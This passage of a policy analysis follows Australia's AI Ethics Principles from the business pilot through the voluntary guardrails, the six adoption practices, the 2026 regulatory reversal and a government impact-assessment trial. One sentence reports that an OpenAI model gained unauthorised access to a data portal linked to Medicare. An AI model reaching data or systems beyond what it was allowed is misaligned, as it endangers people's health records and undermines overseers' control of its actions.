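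A company that has chosen a measure may still lack the data to calculate it. A bank that doesn't record customers' ethnicity, for example, can't calculate error rates by ethnicity. Small trials also often miss differences between groups. If a face matcher fails 4% of one group and 2% of another, a bank would need to test around 1,100 genuine customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

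### The limits of companies' own reports

The case studies are decent evidence that large companies could work through the principles, and of where doing so took effort. Telstra says it wrote a policy and named accountable people, which is a specific claim that its staff and suppliers could contradict. The Human Technology Institute later described the same policy in operation. The institute's accounts draw on Telstra's employees and are friendly in tone, so they are better evidence that the procedures exist than of how well they work.

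The companies' freedom to choose their own systems probably mattered, because every system described in the public accounts had fairly low stakes, at least as its owner ran it. IAG's model prompted a text message, Bill Sense forecast bills, and NAB's software could pass people but not refuse them. None of these systems set a price, declined a loan or rejected a job applicant. iTnews reported that Telstra had previously used AI to vet applicants for temporary contact centre jobs, and a detailed account of that system would have been a much harder test of fairness and contestability.

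The accounts also contain almost no failures. No company reported abandoning a system because of the principles, or finding that one group of customers got worse results than another. Companies could leave out embarrassing findings, so readers can't tell whether there were any. Nobody outside the companies published a check of the results.

Commonwealth Bank's later use of an AI voice bot shows why such checks are useful. The bank cut call-centre jobs after introducing the bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. Union members reported that calls were increasing, and Cyber Daily described managers asking team leaders to answer phones while the bank offered overtime. After a dispute at the Fair Work Commission, the bank reversed the cuts and offered the staff their jobs back.

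## From the pilot to the voluntary guardrails and their replacement, 2021 to 2026

Research from around the time of the pilot found that other Australian organisations had much the same trouble with AI ethics as the pilot companies. The government later wrote ten voluntary guardrails that were more specific than the principles, proposed compulsory ones for risky uses of AI, and then condensed the voluntary guardrails into six practices.

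### The same difficulties elsewhere

CEDA ran workshops with its member organisations in late 2021 and early 2022, and judged the problems participants described "broadly consistent" with those found in the pilot. Participants struggled to check AI suppliers and the systems they sold. They found fairness easy to endorse but hard to define in a business decision. Some said all their staff had to take privacy training, while AI training was voluntary or aimed at technical teams.

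In polls during the workshops, a third of participants thought that business leaders in their organisation misunderstood responsible AI practices, and a quarter thought the same of their risk and compliance teams. Drawing on the pilot, the department had advised businesses to handle AI through their existing risk processes, but this works only if the teams running those processes understand AI. Just 12% of participants said that trust and consumer confidence in AI was a high priority for their organisation at the time, but 88% expected it to become one.

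CEDA warned that its findings were not statistically representative and that people who attended such workshops probably worked for more engaged organisations. The workshops were also not fully independent of the pilot, because one of the three experts who introduced them, Catriona Wallace, was the founder of the pilot company Flamingo AI. Participants may therefore have heard about some of these problems before describing their own.

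Interviews at the national science agency, CSIRO, avoid that problem because they took place from February to April 2021, before the department released the case studies. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 of the agency's scientists and engineers, which lasted a median of 37 minutes. Interviewees read a summary of the eight principles, picked the three or four most relevant to their work, and explained how they dealt with those.

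Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency in 18 and privacy in 17. Fairness came up in ten, contestability in eight and human-centred values in three. These counts show which principles came to mind, not how easy they were to apply. Still, engineers who seldom think about contestability are unlikely to build a way to challenge a system's results unless someone asks for it.

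Several interviewees described conflicts between principles. Removing personal details from data, or adding random noise to hide individuals, protects privacy but can make a model less useful. Finding out who was responsible for a failure may require information that people want to keep private. One interviewee's team chose data that raised no privacy concerns because other data was too difficult to work with. The interview documents a team choosing an easier project for ethical reasons, while outsiders can only suspect that the pilot companies did the same.

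The interviews covered a single research organisation, and Emma Schleiger, who co-wrote the paper reporting them, had also co-written the 2019 discussion paper. But they provide a detailed account from people who build AI systems, which the public record of the pilot lacks.

Surveys suggest that many businesses didn't notice these difficulties in their own work. The 2022 Responsible AI Index, a survey of Australian organisations, found that 82% believed they were practising AI responsibly, but fewer than 24% had measures to ensure it. In June 2023, Gradient Institute and the National AI Centre, then part of CSIRO, published *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, a guide to practices and resources for applying the principles.

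### The ten guardrails

The government consulted the public on AI regulation in 2023 and responded in January 2024. It promised a voluntary safety standard as an immediate step and said it was considering compulsory guardrails for high-risk settings, according to iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*.

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard came out in September 2024. Its ten guardrails, set out in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, ask organisations to:

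1. set up and publish a process for accountability, with an overall owner for AI, a strategy and training;
2. identify and manage risks throughout a system's life;
3. protect AI systems, and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test systems before use and monitor them afterwards;
5. keep meaningful human control;
6. tell people about AI-enabled decisions, dealings with AI and AI-generated content;
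7. give people affected by AI a way to challenge its use or results;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. consult the people affected, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

The standard is much more specific than the principles. Under the accountability principle, responsible people should be identifiable. The first guardrail has 21 numbered actions, such as giving accountable staff enough resources and recording what happens to people who exceed the organisation's agreed limits on risk.

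Some of the changes relate to problems in the pilot. IAG had set contestability aside because its text messages had no significant effect on customers. The seventh guardrail covers people "impacted by AI systems", without the word "significantly", so an insurer following it would find IAG's argument harder to make. The third guardrail includes a review of privacy policies that covers the use of personal data to train AI. This partly answers Anna Johnston's 2019 complaint about the privacy principle, although the instruction to review a policy doesn't specify when such training is acceptable.

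Much of the standard's explanatory text also used the word "must", which the department had removed from the draft principles in 2019. The word had no legal force, because the standard was voluntary and created no new duties.

In the same month, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a proposals paper on compulsory guardrails for high-risk settings. The department proposed a definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails for developers and deployers, and several ways to put them into law. The tenth guardrail would have required a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system complied with the rules, whereas the tenth in the voluntary standard covers consultation. This would have been a large step beyond the pilot, in which each company assessed itself. The paper drew more than 300 submissions, according to the department's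 *Published responses*.

### Did the pilot shape the guardrails?

Most of the pilot's lessons have some counterpart in the voluntary standard:

| Lesson from the pilot | Closest guardrail | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers stay accountable for the AI they buy, and depend on suppliers for information | 1 and 8: leaders can't outsource accountability, and organisations share information along the supply chain | Close |
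| Developers struggle to manage a system's effects once a customer runs it | 8: organisations share what others need to manage the risks | Partial, because the customer still controls the system |
| Buyer and supplier should consider changing an unsuitable system | 2: buyers learn how a supplier manages risk and put agreed processes in the contract | Loose |
| Staff need training | 1: organisations look for gaps in training and fill them | Close |
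| Existing risk and data processes should cover AI | 1 and 3: organisations write new AI policies only to fill gaps, and adapt their data governance | Close |
| Fairness is hard to judge and measure | 10: deployers look for bias and reduce its effects | Loose, because this restates the task that companies found hard |

The guardrails resemble the pilot's lessons in places, but this is poor evidence that the pilot influenced them. Officials writing guidance on AI in 2024 would probably have recommended staff training and careful buying even without the pilot. The guardrails on contestability and record-keeping have no counterpart among the pilot's lessons, and the advice on AI-generated content reflects a technology that few businesses used in 2020.

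The standard's basis in the AI Ethics Principles is much better documented. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources marked groups of actions with the principles they support, and included the principles in the standard's 16-entry list of sources. The list does not include the pilot, its case studies or its lessons.

Two of the entries were major models for the guardrails, and the department said that the guardrails align with both. One is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and checks that control its use of AI. The department used the same term throughout the first guardrail. The other is the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST.

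The list also includes other possible sources for the advice on buying AI, the closest match in the table. They include the British government's 2020 guidelines for AI procurement, a 2023 World Economic Forum guide on how private companies should buy AI, and a 2024 Canadian tribunal decision that held a company liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The department could have reached the same advice from these sources without the pilot.

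The pilot may still have had some influence, since the same department ran it and published the standard, and officials don't always cite earlier work they draw on. But the department credited a temporary expert group with helping to develop the mandatory guardrails, and nothing in the standard's sources connects a specific guardrail to a finding by NAB, Telstra or any other pilot company.

### Six practices, and the fate of the mandatory proposal

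On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre, by then part of the department, published the Guidance for AI Adoption. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that businesses had asked for clearer and simpler advice. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condensed the ten guardrails into six practices:

1. Decide who is accountable.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly.
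3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information.
5. Test and monitor.
6. Maintain human control.

The replacement guidance addressed developers as well as deployers, who had been the standard's main audience. One lesson of the pilot was that developers can lose control of their systems, and guidance written mostly for buyers could address only the buyer's side of that problem.

Fairness, privacy and contestability no longer appear in any of the six headings, so a small business that reads only the headings could miss them. This is a drawback of shortening the guidance. In a longer version for people implementing the practices, the Australian Government included an appendix that maps the old standard to the new practices, and described the practices as aligned with the AI Ethics Principles.

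The government in effect abandoned its proposal for mandatory guardrails, though it left itself room to regulate later if existing laws fell short. The National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, based the government's approach on existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, and set out how a recently announced AI Safety Institute would test AI systems and advise regulators. Its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, promotes the six practices and doesn't mention the mandatory guardrails. The law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* concluded that Australia would not mandate them. The University of Melbourne's *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* went further and said that the government had "officially abandoned" the proposal.

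The government changed direction within eight months. In July 2026 it set up an Office of AI to design and legislate national AI standards, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* described the move as a reversal, from voluntary standards to a compulsory national framework. On 10 November 2026 the prime minister announced a new regulator and binding safety rules for companies developing the most advanced AI. The announcement followed an incident in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that these companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly.

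These plans have a different target from the 2024 proposal, which would have applied to developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings. A bank that uses an ordinary model to decide who gets a loan doesn't train frontier AI, so the November rules would change little about how it treats applicants. The government intends to legislate in early 2027. As of early December 2026, no law requires a business to follow the ten guardrails or the six practices.

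The duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies starts on 10 December and will affect such a bank sooner. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, notes that under the privacy regulator's guidance, the duty can still apply when a person reviews a program's output. Having staff check the software's results, as NAB did with its face matching, therefore isn't enough to exempt a company from disclosure. The 2024 proposal would have required much more than disclosure.

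### The principles inside government

The AI Ethics Principles have kept a more direct role in government's own use of AI. In June 2024 the federal, state and territory governments agreed on a national framework for checking that public agencies use AI responsibly, and organised its recommended practices around the eight principles. A taskforce co-led by the industry department and the federal Digital Transformation Agency ran from September 2023 to June 2024. It drafted an impact assessment tool to help agencies check whether a particular use of AI is consistent with the principles.

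The draft tool has 11 sections. In the first three, an official describes the project, its expected benefits and its main risks. If every risk is low, a senior executive can approve the project and the assessment ends. If any risk is medium or high, the official answers further questions, such as how the agency will measure fairness and how people can contest a result. The last section requires legal review.

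The Digital Transformation Agency tried out the tool with 21 volunteer agencies from September to November 2024. Its *Context, data and rationale* reports 43 assessments. Twenty-two ended after the first three sections, 14 went further, and agencies didn't specify the type of the other seven. Only two projects had a high-risk rating. None of the 14 longer assessments reached the end or got through legal review.

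The agency also collected 23 survey responses from 16 of the agencies. Fifteen respondents said the tool had helped them find risks that their existing processes would have missed. The agency gives this as 65% in one place and 68% in another, apparently because it left one unanswered survey out of the second calculation. If it calculated the 41% who said the assessment had led to changes in their project the same way, that was nine of 22 respondents. This figure counts projects that changed, which the public accounts of the business pilot don't do, but it doesn't measure how large the changes were.

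The risk assessment caused the most trouble. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* reports that 43% of survey responses named it as a difficult section. The draft asked officials to rate each risk after allowing for any safeguards, so they had to judge both the danger and the quality of the protection in a single rating. For example, if an agency wanted to use AI to sort applications for a benefit, an official who trusted the staff checking the results might rate the risk as low, and the assessment would end before anyone asked how the system treated different groups of applicants.

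The agency acknowledged that some projects rated low may have deserved a higher rating. It recommended that officials rate the risk before counting the safeguards, and that they be given clearer questions and more guidance. The business pilot had a similar weakness, because each company judged whether its own system had a "significant impact". Telstra reached a similar solution to the agency's with its yes-or-no questions in plain English.

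Other recommendations dealt with legal review and making assessments mandatory, while allowing agencies some flexibility in how they fit the assessments into existing processes. The trial gave little support for a central body to oversee high-risk projects, but it included only two such projects, too few to test the idea fairly.

Agencies have been slower to explain their AI to the public. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) wrote in *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point* that the results of the government's transparency measures had "not been great". In one small example, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* (2025) in April 2026, but the page still directed readers to the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the department had replaced almost six months earlier.

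Like the business pilot, the government trial relied on volunteers, who mostly brought low-risk systems, and it included no outside check of whether a system was fair. But the Digital Transformation Agency gave all participants the same tool and survey, published the numbers, and listed the reasons to be careful with them. It could therefore identify which questions people found hardest and change them.

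The business pilot gave more detail about the AI systems themselves than the trial by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). A reader can find out why IAG set its threshold at 0.85 and roughly how many customers it may have warned by mistake. The trial reports contain no comparable account of any agency's system. The DTA studied how officials completed the assessments and paid little attention to what they wrote in them, and most of the projects were still at an early stage.
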